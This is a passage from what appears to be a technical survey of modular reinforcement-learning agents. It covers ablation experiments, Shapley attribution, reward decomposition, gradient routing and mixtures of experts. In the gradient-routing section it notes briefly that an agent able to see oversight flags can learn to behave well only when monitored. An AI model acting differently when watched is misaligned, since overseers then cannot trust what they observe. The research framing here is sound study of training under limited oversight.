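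Even without collisions, the head may combine the two sets of features so that the response to a cow depends on zombies. Some of this dependence is desirable, because a hunter can take only one action per step, and if the cow and the zombie are on the same side, approaching one means approaching the other. Good play on a mixed board may therefore require behaviours that are not fully separable.

### Agents that had never seen cows and zombies together

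The best evidence for separability in OCARL comes from tests on unfamiliar combinations of creatures. Yi and colleagues trained agents in three ways and then tested all of them on the board with four zombies and four cows:

| Training boards | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| One zombie or one cow | More creatures, and both kinds together |
| One zombie and one cow | More creatures |
| Four zombies or four cows | Both kinds together |

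The results are averages over 12 seeds. OCARL was the only method to make significant progress on the test board. The agents trained with one zombie and one cow did slightly better there than agents trained on the test board. The comparison agents, including PPO with an ordinary network, improved on their training boards but did not generalise.

Yi and colleagues then replaced the category modules with one universal network but kept the category loss. After training on boards with only one kind of creature at a time, this version almost completely failed the test. A version with the modules but without the category loss still benefited, though less consistently than the full agent.

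Unlike in the ablation test, no part of the agent is damaged here, so unusual output from a replacement module can't explain these results. The architecture did not guarantee success, since the head had never received features from cows and zombies at the same time, and attention had never mixed the two. If zombie features had regularly hidden cow features in the maximum, or if unfamiliar input from attention had disrupted the modules' output, the return should have been low. The comparison with the universal network also indicates that the success came from the modules.

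It is less clear how they did so. The universal network also applies the same function to every cow, wherever the cow stands, so one might expect it to generalise too. One possible explanation is that a board with only one kind of creature allows a shortcut. The network can use attention to detect which kind of board it is on and switch its whole way of playing, but neither way suits a mixed board. A cow module benefits less from this shortcut because it only processes cows. Yi and colleagues do not test this explanation. They describe the universal network as similar to the one in RRL, so it may also differ from the original in small ways besides replacing several networks with one.

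Agent B, whose modules only locate objects, would also pass the test, because it chooses the same actions as agent A on mixed boards. Passing is therefore evidence that the behaviours can be combined, but not that each is encoded in its module.

A high return also doesn't show that the hunter can chase cows and avoid zombies at the same time. It could kill the four zombies first and then catch the cows, for a full return of $4 + 4 + 5 = 13$. To find out, one would have to look at the moments when a cow and a zombie are both close.

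Finally, Yi and colleagues ablated different agents from the ones that generalised. The ablated agents had trained with cows and zombies together, so their cow modules could have learned to take zombies into account. The agents that generalised had trained with each creature on a separate board, which rules this out. Chasing and avoiding may well be separable in those agents but entangled in the ablated ones.

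### Sharing out the credit among many parts

When there are more than two parts, disabling them singly or in pairs can miss a great deal. A researcher can instead disable many combinations and calculate how much each part contributes overall. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, based such a method on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the gains from cooperation among the players.

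Imagine switching on the parts of a network one at a time, in some order, and noting how much each part improves performance when its turn comes. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the performance with only the parts in $S$ switched on, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

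The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

Shapley values give credit to redundant units, which single ablations can miss. Suppose either of two units is enough to keep a pole upright, so performance is 1 with one or both of them and 0 with neither. Removing only one unit does not change performance, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Adding a unit improves performance by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so each unit's Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is ½.

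In the earlier example, the cow module's Shapley value is the average of its effect on return with the zombie module off ($2.55 - 1.55 = 1.00$) and on ($5.85 - 3.65 = 2.20$), which is 1.60. The zombie module's value is 2.70. The two values sum to 4.30, the whole difference in return between the intact agent and one without either module. However, each value includes half of the interaction of 1.2, so Shapley values alone can't show whether two behaviours are separable. The method of Keinan and colleagues also measures interactions between parts.

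OCARL has five modules in Hunter, which give only $2^5 = 32$ combinations, few enough to test them all on a mixed board. A network of 50 neurons has about $10^{15}$ combinations, so the values must be estimated from a sample.

### Evolved agents that eat food and avoid poison

Keinan and colleagues belonged to Eytan Ruppin's group, which had developed its methods partly on simulated agents with a task much like Hunter's. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a typical experiment. The agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid with 250 pieces of poison scattered everywhere and 30 pieces of food, all in one corner. Its score after 150 steps is the amount of food it has eaten minus the amount of poison. A network of 15 to 50 neurons controls the agent. Simulated evolution sets the connection strengths over 10,000 to 30,000 generations by letting higher-scoring agents reproduce more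 often, with random mutations.

These networks have no modules for food or poison. Analysis showed that a "command neuron" switches the network between two modes. The agent first searches for the food zone. When it eats a piece of food, the command neuron changes state, and the agent starts to forage in the area. Each mode is a behaviour, but neither is specific to one category of object.

The agent's senses make a division by category unlikely. It can detect that something lies in the cells ahead, but it can tell food from poison only in the cell where it stands. It therefore has to approach both in the same way, and can avoid poison only by not eating it. An engineer couldn't stop the agent from approaching poison without also stopping it from approaching food.

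In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin measured how much each neuron contributed to performance in three evolved agents. Their method, which predates the group's use of Shapley values, assigns each neuron a contribution. To predict performance after a lesion, it adds up the contributions of the intact neurons and converts the sum into a performance score, using a curve that never falls as the sum rises. It adjusts the contributions and the curve until the predictions match the results of a sample of lesions.

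They first tried this on a network of ten neurons that they had built by hand to be difficult to analyse. Lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of three neurons with overlapping roles. Rating neurons by how closely their activity followed the network's performance was also misleading, because a neuron with no influence received a high rating. The new method avoided both errors after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the actual results.

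In the three evolved agents, the correlations were above 0.99, and the command neuron had a high contribution in each. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues measured how far the task depended on a few neurons by dividing the standard deviation of the contributions by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if one neuron makes the entire contribution. The agents had values of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so each depended on some neurons more than others, but not on one alone.

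The contributions also depend on what a lesion does. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues disconnected the motor neurons from the rest of the network but let them keep controlling the agent's movements. In the agent with a sensor for its own position, the motor neurons' contributions were close to zero, although it could not have moved without them. In the other two agents they were substantial, because those networks used feedback from the motor neurons as a form of memory.

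Later work by the group supports using combined lesions. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003) found that, in evolved agents, contributions fitted to many lesions predicted the effects of new combinations of lesions significantly better than single lesions did. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) applied the Shapley method to evolved agents as well, in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*.

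A neuron could contribute to the overall score by helping the agent find food or by stopping it from eating poison, and a measure such as the drop in return does not show which. The method of Aharonov-Barki and colleagues can handle several tasks separately, so one could score food eaten and poison avoided as two tasks and compare each neuron's contributions to them. For OCARL, one could similarly calculate Shapley values for approach and retreat instead of return.

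### A double ablation in an image classifier

Few studies have disabled two parts of a modular network both separately and together. Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) did this in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as deer, cats and aeroplanes. The network has 24 sub-networks of 32 units each, and 23 of them communicate only through the central one. The intact network classified 62.6% of the test images correctly.

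Without sub-network 9, the network mainly lost the ability to recognise deer. Without sub-network 18, it never answered "cat" or "dog", did much worse on several other classes, and answered "deer" for most images of animals. Because these effects were nearly opposite, Ennis and colleagues removed both sub-networks together. The number of "deer" answers returned to normal, but the network recognised only 254 of the 1,000 deer. It still never answered "cat" or "dog", and it answered "aeroplane" more often. Ennis and colleagues describe the weaknesses caused by the two removals as largely additive.

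This is some evidence that parts of a network can have separable effects, but it comes from a single pair of ablations, chosen because their effects were opposite. Ennis and colleagues also judged additivity from the overall pattern of answers and did not calculate an interaction for each class. Totals can hide errors. For example, the number of "deer" answers was normal, but most of them were wrong.

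The other ablations suggest that the two sub-networks depend heavily on the rest of the network. Disabling their internal connections had the same effects as removing them, but cutting off their direct input from the image did not. Ennis and colleagues infer that both process signals from the central sub-network, without which the whole classifier performs very badly.

They also conclude that removing sub-network 18 produced so many "deer" answers because a network unable to answer "cat" or "dog" gives those images to the nearest remaining class, not because the sub-network normally signals "not a deer". The same can happen in a hunter. When a cow and a zombie are on the same side, removing agent A's zombie module raises its probability of stepping towards them from 0.42 to 0.79, although its cow module works exactly as before.

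## Tying a behaviour to a module during training

OCARL's routing determines which objects a module processes, but its training doesn't tie the module to a particular way of treating them. All the modules learn from the same total reward, through the same head. In other agents, a module has its own reward, receives only certain learning updates, or trains on its own set of examples. What we can learn by removing a module depends on whether its training fixed its reward, its updates, or its examples.

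### Modules with their own rewards

A module that learns from only one part of the reward, such as the reward for catching cows, can give each action a value, as the Q-functions of Cobo and colleagues do. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described an agent made of such modules. A central arbitrator adds up their values and takes the action with the highest total:

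$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

where $Q_k(s,a)$ is the value that module $k$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$.

The rewards in this example are invented. A hunter is in a room with a cow and a zombie, and it can either grab the cow or leave by the back door. Grabbing the cow gives a reward of 1 but lets the zombie catch the hunter, which gives a reward of −2. Either action ends the game.

| Action | Cow module | Zombie module | Sum |
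|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the cow | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is higher for leaving. If each module output only an action, the two modules would output different actions and the agent would have no way to choose between them. If the agent followed whichever module had the highest single value, it would grab the cow, which is the problem Cobo and colleagues described in Space Invaders. Adding the values works because they are all in units of reward, so a large loss can outweigh a small gain.

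A module of this kind computes preferences among actions, which is one of the stronger meanings of "encode". An experimenter can run it alone, by having the agent take whichever action the module gives the highest value, and watch what the agent does. This isn't possible with OCARL's zombie module, because its 32 numbers can't be used to choose an action without the shared head.

### When each module expects to stay in control

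Now suppose that the hunter starts in the doorway. It can enter the room, or it can stay out and catch a calf for a sure reward of 0.4, which ends the game. The value of entering depends on what the hunter will do inside, and there are several ways for a module to estimate that:

| Assumed action inside the room | Cow module's value for entering | Zombie module's value for entering | Sum | Decision |
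|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever is best for the module itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | Enter |
| Whatever the whole agent will do | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stay out |
| A random action | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Stay out |

In the top row, the cow module's value is based on the hunter grabbing the cow, and the zombie module's value is based on it leaving, but the hunter can't do both. Once it enters, the sum of the two values is higher for leaving, so it leaves with nothing, though it could have taken the calf.

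The error comes from the rule that updates each module's values. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets the faulty rule beside a repaired one:

$$\text{own best action:}\quad Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

$$\text{whole agent's action:}\quad Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

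Here $r_k$ is the module's part of the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Russell and Zimdars had already identified the problem in 2003. They showed that the whole agent reaches the best policy if each module learns by Sarsa, which uses the action the agent actually takes next. The result is worse if each module uses ordinary Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action that is best for that module.

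However, the repair makes the modules harder to separate. Suppose we delete the zombie module from each agent. With the faulty rule, the cow module assigns entering a value of 1, so the hunter no longer avoids the room and walks in to grab the cow. With the repaired rule, the cow module assigns entering a value of 0, because the hunter never grabbed that cow during training. The hunter still stays out, provided that the cow module's input shows the zombie, but if we place it inside the room, it grabs the cow. An experimenter could therefore conclude that avoidance had survived or vanished, depending on where the test began.

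Good coordination puts some of the zombie avoidance into the module for chasing cows. The rule that keeps the zombie's influence out of that module also leads to worse decisions.

### Chasing and avoiding in Ms. Pac-Man

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tested separate rewards on a much larger problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player earns points for eating pellets, fruit and blue ghosts, and has to avoid ordinary ghosts. The researchers gave their agent the positions of all the objects, added a penalty of 1,000 for touching an ordinary ghost, and split the reward so that every object had its own part.

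The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start and 23,770 from random starts. The human scores used for comparison were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best scores from earlier learning agents were 6,673 and 2,251. Those agents lacked the split reward and the same knowledge of the game. But when van Seijen and colleagues gave an ordinary agent the object positions, its score hardly changed, so the positions alone don't explain the difference.

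This agent learns close to 1,800 functions, each for one location on a map, and has no separate network for fleeing from ghosts. Each function estimates how well each action leads to its location, assuming that Ms. Pac-Man moves at random afterwards. To get an object's values, the agent multiplies the function for the object's current location by a fixed number: 10 for a pellet, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost.

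The agent therefore uses the same function for a blue ghost and an ordinary ghost on the same spot, and it approaches the blue one and avoids the other only because the multiplier's sign differs. Changing that sign would turn avoidance into pursuit, while deleting the function would impair both behaviours at that location. Two opposite behaviours can thus share nearly all of their computation, even when every object has a separate reward.

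Assuming random movement avoids the conflict between modules in the doorway example. Every module's values are then based on the same future behaviour, so they add up exactly to the total reward that a randomly moving agent can expect. An agent that plays well would expect a different total, but van Seijen and colleagues found that choosing the action with the highest total value worked well in many navigation tasks.

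The behaviours still interfered with each other in the sum. During training, an early version of the agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. It had trouble finishing levels because the ghosts' values outweighed those of the last few pellets. For example, if a step towards the last pellet raises that pellet's function by 0.1 and a ghost's function by 0.002, then after multiplication the step gains 1 point for the pellet and loses 2 for the ghost, so the agent turns back. With many pellets in the same direction, it would have gone ahead. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the total for all point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10.

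Each function learned without using the others' values, but the agent avoided ghosts more readily as training went on, which made it worse at collecting the last pellets. Independent modules don't guarantee separable behaviours, because the agent can take only one action at a time.

Separate rewards do not require separate modules either. In a simpler task, van Seijen and colleagues trained an agent to collect fruit on a 10 by 10 grid. Ten sets of outputs, one for each possible fruit location, shared a hidden layer of 250 units. The same network performed clearly better when trained on a split reward than on the total reward. The benefit therefore came from what the outputs had to learn, not from dividing the network.

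### Dividing the reward by need

A designer can also split the reward by the agent's needs instead of by object. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) proposed giving each objective its own specialist module and combining the modules' action values. The group's later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), treats an agent as a collection of such modules that compete to control its actions. These agents were much better at keeping a set of internal variables stable than agents that maximised a single combined measure. According to the study, the same principles partly explain human "multiple selves".

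A module for hunger could make the agent approach a cow, a plant or anything else that provides food, so it wouldn't correspond to a category such as cows. The agent's preference for a cow would fade once it had eaten. The behaviour of the agents in ForageWorld depended on their food level, so a hunger module fits them better than a rule that every category has one behaviour.

### Confining learning updates to one module

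*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) tied behaviours to modules without splitting the reward. When a network learns from an outcome, the training program works backwards from the result to calculate how each parameter should change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. The agent still uses the whole network to choose an action, but only the selected parts learn from the outcome. In OCARL, by contrast, a zombie's cell neither passes through the cow module nor updates it.

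The test environment was a 5-by-5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The agent started on a random square and moved north, south, east or west. An episode ended when the agent reached either object, or after 32 steps. The goal was to train an agent that goes to the diamond and not to the ghost.

Training was difficult because the trainers usually didn't know which object the agent had reached. At the start of each episode, the diamond and the ghost each receive a flag with a probability called the oversight level. If the agent reaches a flagged object, the training program can identify the object. Otherwise, it can detect only that the agent reached one. The agent can see the flags, so it can learn to behave well only when it is being monitored.

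The network has two experts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and each receives the whole grid as input. A third network, the gate, outputs a number $\Gamma(s)$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much each expert contributes:

$$h(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_{diamond}(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_{ghost}(s)$$

Both experts share a single linear layer that turns $h(s)$ into action probabilities. During training, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either object, so it never loses anything by going to the ghost.

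Routing applies only to the labelled episodes. If the agent reached a flagged diamond, the update can change the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and an extra loss pushes the gate towards the diamond expert. If the agent reached a flagged ghost, the reverse happens. In unlabelled episodes, both experts and the gate learn as usual. After training, the researchers remove the ghost expert by setting the gate to 1 everywhere, then test what remains.

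The remaining agent went to the diamond, even when neither object had a flag. Performance was measured as a return that counts 1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost, discounted so that shorter paths score higher. At an oversight level of 1%, the agent outperformed the comparison methods and achieved performance that Cloud and colleagues call nontrivial. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

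One comparison agent lost a point for reaching a flagged ghost and gained one for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid flagged ghosts, but it walked to an unflagged ghost if that was closer than the diamond. Another comparison agent learned only from episodes with a known outcome. It never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond when the oversight level was below 40%, however long it trained.

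### What removing the ghost expert showed

This ablation is stronger evidence than the one in Hunter because both experts process every board, so neither is idle when the experimenter removes the other. The design also did not guarantee success, as other versions of the agent show. When Cloud and colleagues kept the routing but fixed the gate at 0.5, the experts specialised early in training, but on average the specialisation faded. When they kept the gate but dropped the routing, the experts did not specialise reliably.

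The result supports only the claim that, without the ghost expert, the rest of the network can reach diamonds and rarely seeks out ghosts. The remaining agent doesn't avoid ghosts, and it walks straight into one that stands on the shortest path to the diamond. At an oversight level of 10%, its return was therefore about 0.2 lower than that of a comparison agent trained on random episodes whose outcomes were all visible. Removing an agent's tendency to approach something leaves it indifferent to that thing, and it has to learn avoidance separately.

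Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities from dispositions, either of which an expert might contain. A capability is processing that a behaviour requires, such as detecting the ghost and finding the shortest path to it. A disposition is processing that determines whether the agent uses that path. In the invented agent B, whose modules only locate objects, the zombie module held part of a capability and the head held the disposition.

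If the ablation removes a capability, an engineer can freeze the remaining features and train new layers on top, because those features can't support the unwanted behaviour. But capabilities often overlap. For example, walking to a diamond and walking to a ghost both require finding a path. In the grid experiment, each expert could learn to find paths separately, because the two shared only the last layer. OCARL's modules share an encoder and an attention step, so an ability needed for both chasing and avoiding may lie outside the modules.

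If the agent has lost only a disposition, overlap is less of a problem, but further training might bring the disposition back. The engineer would therefore have to use the damaged agent as it is, and its remaining parts may have to act in situations that the missing part used to handle. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the reduced agent still acting coherently, which is not guaranteed. They also call their environment simplistic and narrow, and report that the method is sensitive to its settings.

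### Labels that miss some cases

They used language models to test what happens when labels are incomplete. They trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They added extra units to the network, routed the learning from labelled tree stories towards those units, and then deleted the units. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this method removed more of the model's ability with tree stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did.

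Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Once the extra units have learned something useful from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. That leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. Absorption may also explain why labels for 1% of outcomes were enough to affect the agent on the grid.

They also tried strictly separate experts, with each story passing through only one expert per layer, which is closer to OCARL's design. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting the tree expert made the model better at tree stories. The other expert had learned from all the unlabelled tree stories and had far more training data overall. SPACE misses no objects in Hunter, but it misses some entirely in Crafter, where the background module could likewise learn to deal with them. Disabling the module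 named after an object would then reveal little about where the agent's response to that object comes from.

The language experiments include two checks that would improve the test in Hunter. The first is a control model with the same added units and the same deletion, but without routing. Deleting its units had almost no effect, so the damage in the main experiment came from losing what routing had put in the added units. The second check retrains the damaged model on 64 tree stories to measure how much of the ability returns. If a hunter without its zombie module relearned to avoid zombies after a few episodes, most of what avoidance requires was probably already outside that module.

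### Experts trained on different objects

A designer can also choose the examples each module learns from. Wan, Liu and Dong (2025) did this in *DexReMoE* for a simulated three-fingered robot hand. The hand faces downwards and has to turn an object in the air to a target orientation, hold it still, and then go on to the next target. The measure of success is the number of consecutive targets it reaches within a fixed time.

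The researchers first trained one policy on all objects. It did well on most but almost always failed on a few, often because a part such as the wing of a model aeroplane had jammed between the fingers. They then made four copies of the policy and trained each further on different objects: one on a broad range, one on aeroplanes, one on trains and one on animals with complicated shapes. Finally, they froze these experts and trained a gate to blend their outputs:

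$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i\,\mathbf{y}_i$$

where $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the movement that expert $i$ proposes and $p_i$ is its weight. The gate computes the weights from the object's shape and a category label that the researchers assigned by hand.

On the objects used in training, the hand averaged 19.62 successes in a row, and 6.05 on its worst object. Among nine other methods, the highest average was 19.02 and the highest score on a worst object was 3.36. The experts therefore made little difference on average but helped with difficult shapes. All results come from simulation.

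Wan and colleagues also tried six experts, one for each object category, and eight experts for finer categories. Both versions did worse on the hardest objects than the version with four. Wan and colleagues suggest that having more experts leaves less data for each and makes the gate less efficient. But the four experts included a generalist and the six did not, which may also explain the difference. Either way, the result is evidence against assuming that one module per category is the best division.

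All of these experts turn objects for the same reward and differ in the shapes they have practised on, so they don't encode different behaviours in the way that chasing and avoiding are different. They also began as copies of one policy, so if the aeroplane expert were removed and the other weights rescaled, the hand would keep most of the skill with aeroplanes that it gained in the original training. This ablation would measure what the extra training added, but Wan and colleagues do not report it.

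Each expert outputs complete movements, so running one alone would be easy. However, blending their outputs can produce a movement that no expert would output alone. If one expert outputs a 20-degree turn of a joint to the left and another a 20-degree turn to the right, weighting them equally produces no movement. Adding the experts' action values and then choosing one action avoids this.

### Experts that acquire their roles through a learned gate

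In other agents, no one assigns the experts roles in advance. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by stage of the task. Its agent is a language model that carries out household tasks, such as finding and heating a potato, in a text-based world. A learned router selects one of four experts at each step, based on the goal, the current observation and the last few steps. Each expert is a small set of adjustments to the same frozen model, and only the selected expert learns from a step. A penalty for switching keeps one expert in use for several steps at a time.

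The number of experts mattered a good deal:

| Experts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One set of adjustments, no router | 88.3% |
| 2 | 91.4% |
| 3 | 91.7% |
| 4 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 85.9% |

The agent did worse with six experts than with no division into experts. Yang and colleagues found that each expert had fewer examples to learn from, the router switched rapidly back and forth in 18% of episodes, and the work was unevenly split among the experts. The gap between four and six experts is nearly four standard errors, but each figure is an average of only three training runs.

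Their experiments also confirm that separate parameters don't ensure separate functions. When they removed a loss that pushes the experts' policies apart, all the experts converged to identical policies, and performance fell to 88.3%, the same as with a single set of adjustments. When they removed a loss that balances the use of the experts, nearly all decisions went to one of them. OCARL has no loss that makes its modules differ. Its fixed routing prevents training from sending nearly all inputs to one module, but two modules could still learn the same function.

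After training, Yang and colleagues labelled their experts' roles as exploring, manipulating objects, navigating, and recovering from errors. One expert handled 82% of manipulation steps, and the router's stages matched human annotations on 87% of steps in 50 episodes. These figures measure when an expert is active, but not whether another expert would have acted differently at the same step, which a swap test would show.

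Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) give further reason for caution in *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*. They trained agents with three experts on simplified versions of three Atari games. One router always sent each game to its own expert, while others learned how to distribute the games. A router that blended the experts did about as well as the fixed one when training alternated between games at every update, but the fixed router was best when each game came in a long block.

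With the learned blend, experts tended to specialise in different games. When Willi and colleagues added a term that made the router use the experts more evenly, specialisation decreased but performance hardly changed. Clearly specialised routing can therefore contribute little to the return. This is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, whose agents got worse when the experts themselves became identical.

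### What an ablation proves under each scheme

The training scheme determines what an experimenter knows about a module before removing it, and so what the removal can add:

| What ties the module to its role | What is known in advance | What removing it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Object category, as in OCARL | Which objects it processes | Whether play against those objects depends on it |
| A separate reward | Which reward its values predict | How much those values affect the agent's choices |
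| Routed updates | Which labelled outcomes could change it | Whether the rest of the network still produces those outcomes |
| Separate training data | Which examples shaped it last | What the extra training added to the common policy |
| A learned gate | Nothing about its role | Whether other experts can do the work it usually does |

When modules have separate rewards, ablating a module is less informative than inspecting its values, which already show its preferences. With a learned gate, the experimenter also has to decide what replaces the missing expert. If the router falls back on its second-ranked expert, the result depends as much on that expert's abilities as on what the removed expert contributed.

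None of these schemes fixes a behaviour pattern directly. Suppose we gave Hunter a module whose only reward was the penalty of 1 for being caught. Hunter could avoid that penalty by keeping away from zombies, but also by shooting them, because a dead zombie can't catch anyone. To obtain a module for avoidance alone, the designer would have to restrict its values to movement and leave shooting to another module. The bonus for clearing the board would need a module too, since it depends on both cows and zombies rather than on either category alone.

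## Whether agents separate object categories without being built to

OCARL's network is divided by object category by design. If agents without category modules learned the same division during training, that would suggest category is a natural way to organise a policy, and make it more plausible that one module encodes chasing and another avoiding. Researchers who looked inside several such agents often found parts that correspond to directions of movement or places still to visit, though one agent did represent different kinds of hazard separately.

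### A penalty on long connections

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained networks in a way that encouraged them to split into parts, but did not specify what each part should do. They used three grid tasks. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal on a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second is a three-dimensional version of the same task. In the third, the agent has to go to whichever of two keys an input indicates. An episode ends early if the agent hits an obstacle or reaches the wrong key, and otherwise runs for at most 100 steps. The only reward is 1 for reaching the target, so the average return is also the success rate.

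In the obstacle tasks, as in Hunter, the agent should approach one kind of object and avoid another. A network that learned to separate objects by category would have one module for the goal and another for the obstacles.

The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position on a flat sheet, with the layers one unit apart and each layer one unit wide. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

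$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc} \sum \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is its length, $d_s$ is a constant set to 0.95, and $\lambda_{cc}$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers all connections, whose lengths range from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. Before multiplying by $\lambda_{cc}$, a weight of 1 adds about 0.05 to the penalty on the shortest connections and 0.38 on the longest. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is also smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. On the longest connections, two weights of 1 add 0.76, while a single weight of 2 adds 0.66.

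A useful connection may be long only because of where its two neurons started, so the training program regularly rearranges neurons. It takes the ten neurons with the largest total weight in each layer, tries swapping each one with every other neuron in that layer, and makes the swap that reduces the penalty most. After 4 million frames of training, the researchers removed the connections and neurons with negligible weights and trained for another 2 million frames without the penalty.

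To find the modules, they adapted the Louvain algorithm, which groups the nodes of a network so that connections within groups are stronger than chance would predict. The standard version often cut a single module into several pieces. The adapted version leaves out the inputs at first, then assigns each one to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises a score, which is the sum of two quantities. One is the isolation of the modules, the average share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it:

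$$I = \frac{W_{int}}{W_{int} + W_{ext}}$$

The other quantity measures how well the groups match a second grouping based on which neurons are active at the same times. As the researchers raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.15, the average isolation rose from 0.775 to 0.949, and the match rose from 0.237 to 0.825.

### Modules for axes of movement

The modules corresponded to axes of movement. On the flat grid with obstacles, one module controlled left and right and the other up and down. The three-dimensional task produced a third module, for forward and backward. In the key task, both modules used the input that indicates the target key, so neither was specific to one key. Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis. Its network formed a single module, although the game contains both a ball and an opponent.

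None of the modules was for obstacles. As the penalty increased, the networks relied more on the goal's coordinates and less on the obstacles', until they used only the goal's. Training under a strong penalty removed obstacle avoidance rather than separating it into its own module.

The format of the task probably favoured this outcome. The agent receives each object's horizontal and vertical position relative to itself as separate numbers, and each action moves it along one axis. A horizontal module can therefore be the only one that influences the left and right actions. A goal module and an obstacle module would both have to influence all the actions, so they could not be isolated from each other.

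However, isolated axis modules are poorly suited to avoiding obstacles. An obstacle one row up blocks the agent's upward move only if it is in the agent's column. A vertical module without horizontal coordinates receives the same number for an obstacle directly above the agent and one diagonally above it. Obstacle coordinates would therefore lose much of their value once the modules separated, which may be why training dropped them.

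The drop in return fits this explanation. At the point where modules emerged, return was 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle task and 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one, but only 0.8% lower in the key task, which has no obstacles. Soligo and colleagues did not test whether losing obstacle information caused the difference.

### Disabling a module and reversing it

Soligo and colleagues checked the modules' roles by changing the parameters of trained networks. To disable a module, they set all its parameters to −50. To disrupt it in another way, they reversed the sign of every parameter. They ran each altered network for 10,000 episodes. These are the returns, averaged over the modules of each network:

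| Network | Intact | One module disabled | One module reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacles | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Keys, strong penalty | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Keys, weak penalty | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Disabling a module reduced movement along its axis. In one key network, the share of vertical moves fell from 51% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%. In the obstacle network, the share of forward and backward moves fell by 83%. The separation was less complete in the key network with the weak penalty, where disabling the vertical module reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the horizontal one reduced horizontal moves by only 42%. The agent uses both axis modules throughout an episode, so unlike in Hunter, the design did not guarantee that disabling one would leave the other unaffected.

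However, these are shares of all steps, and the damaged agents took many more steps. The outcome rates that Soligo and colleagues published imply that the average episode in the first key network grew from about 2.6 steps to about 54. The agent therefore made about 1.3 vertical moves per episode both before and after the damage, but afterwards it also made about 53 horizontal moves. Disabling the module made a vertical move much less likely at any given step, but not impossible.

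For the obstacle network, Soligo and colleagues report that disabling a module lowered the return by 36% on average and reversing one lowered it by 73%. The returns they list imply a drop of about 40% for disabling. They attribute the larger drop from reversing to the agent moving the wrong way along an axis, whereas an agent with a disabled module mostly stops moving along that axis and can still reach a target along another. For example, after they reversed the vertical module in the first key network, 98.6% of the agent's moves were vertical, and it nearly always ran out of time.

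In the key network with the weak penalty, by contrast, disabling a module did more harm than reversing it. Soligo and colleagues do not discuss this, but a weight of −50 is extreme and may also disrupt the rest of the network where modules still share connections. They do suggest that changing activations (the values that neurons output) may work better than changing parameters when modules are less independent.

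They also found that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the share of actions that ended in failure, and concluded that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. This share is misleading for the same reason as the share of vertical moves. In the three-dimensional network, the share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23% to between 47% and 60%, depending on the module.

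### Directions without a penalty

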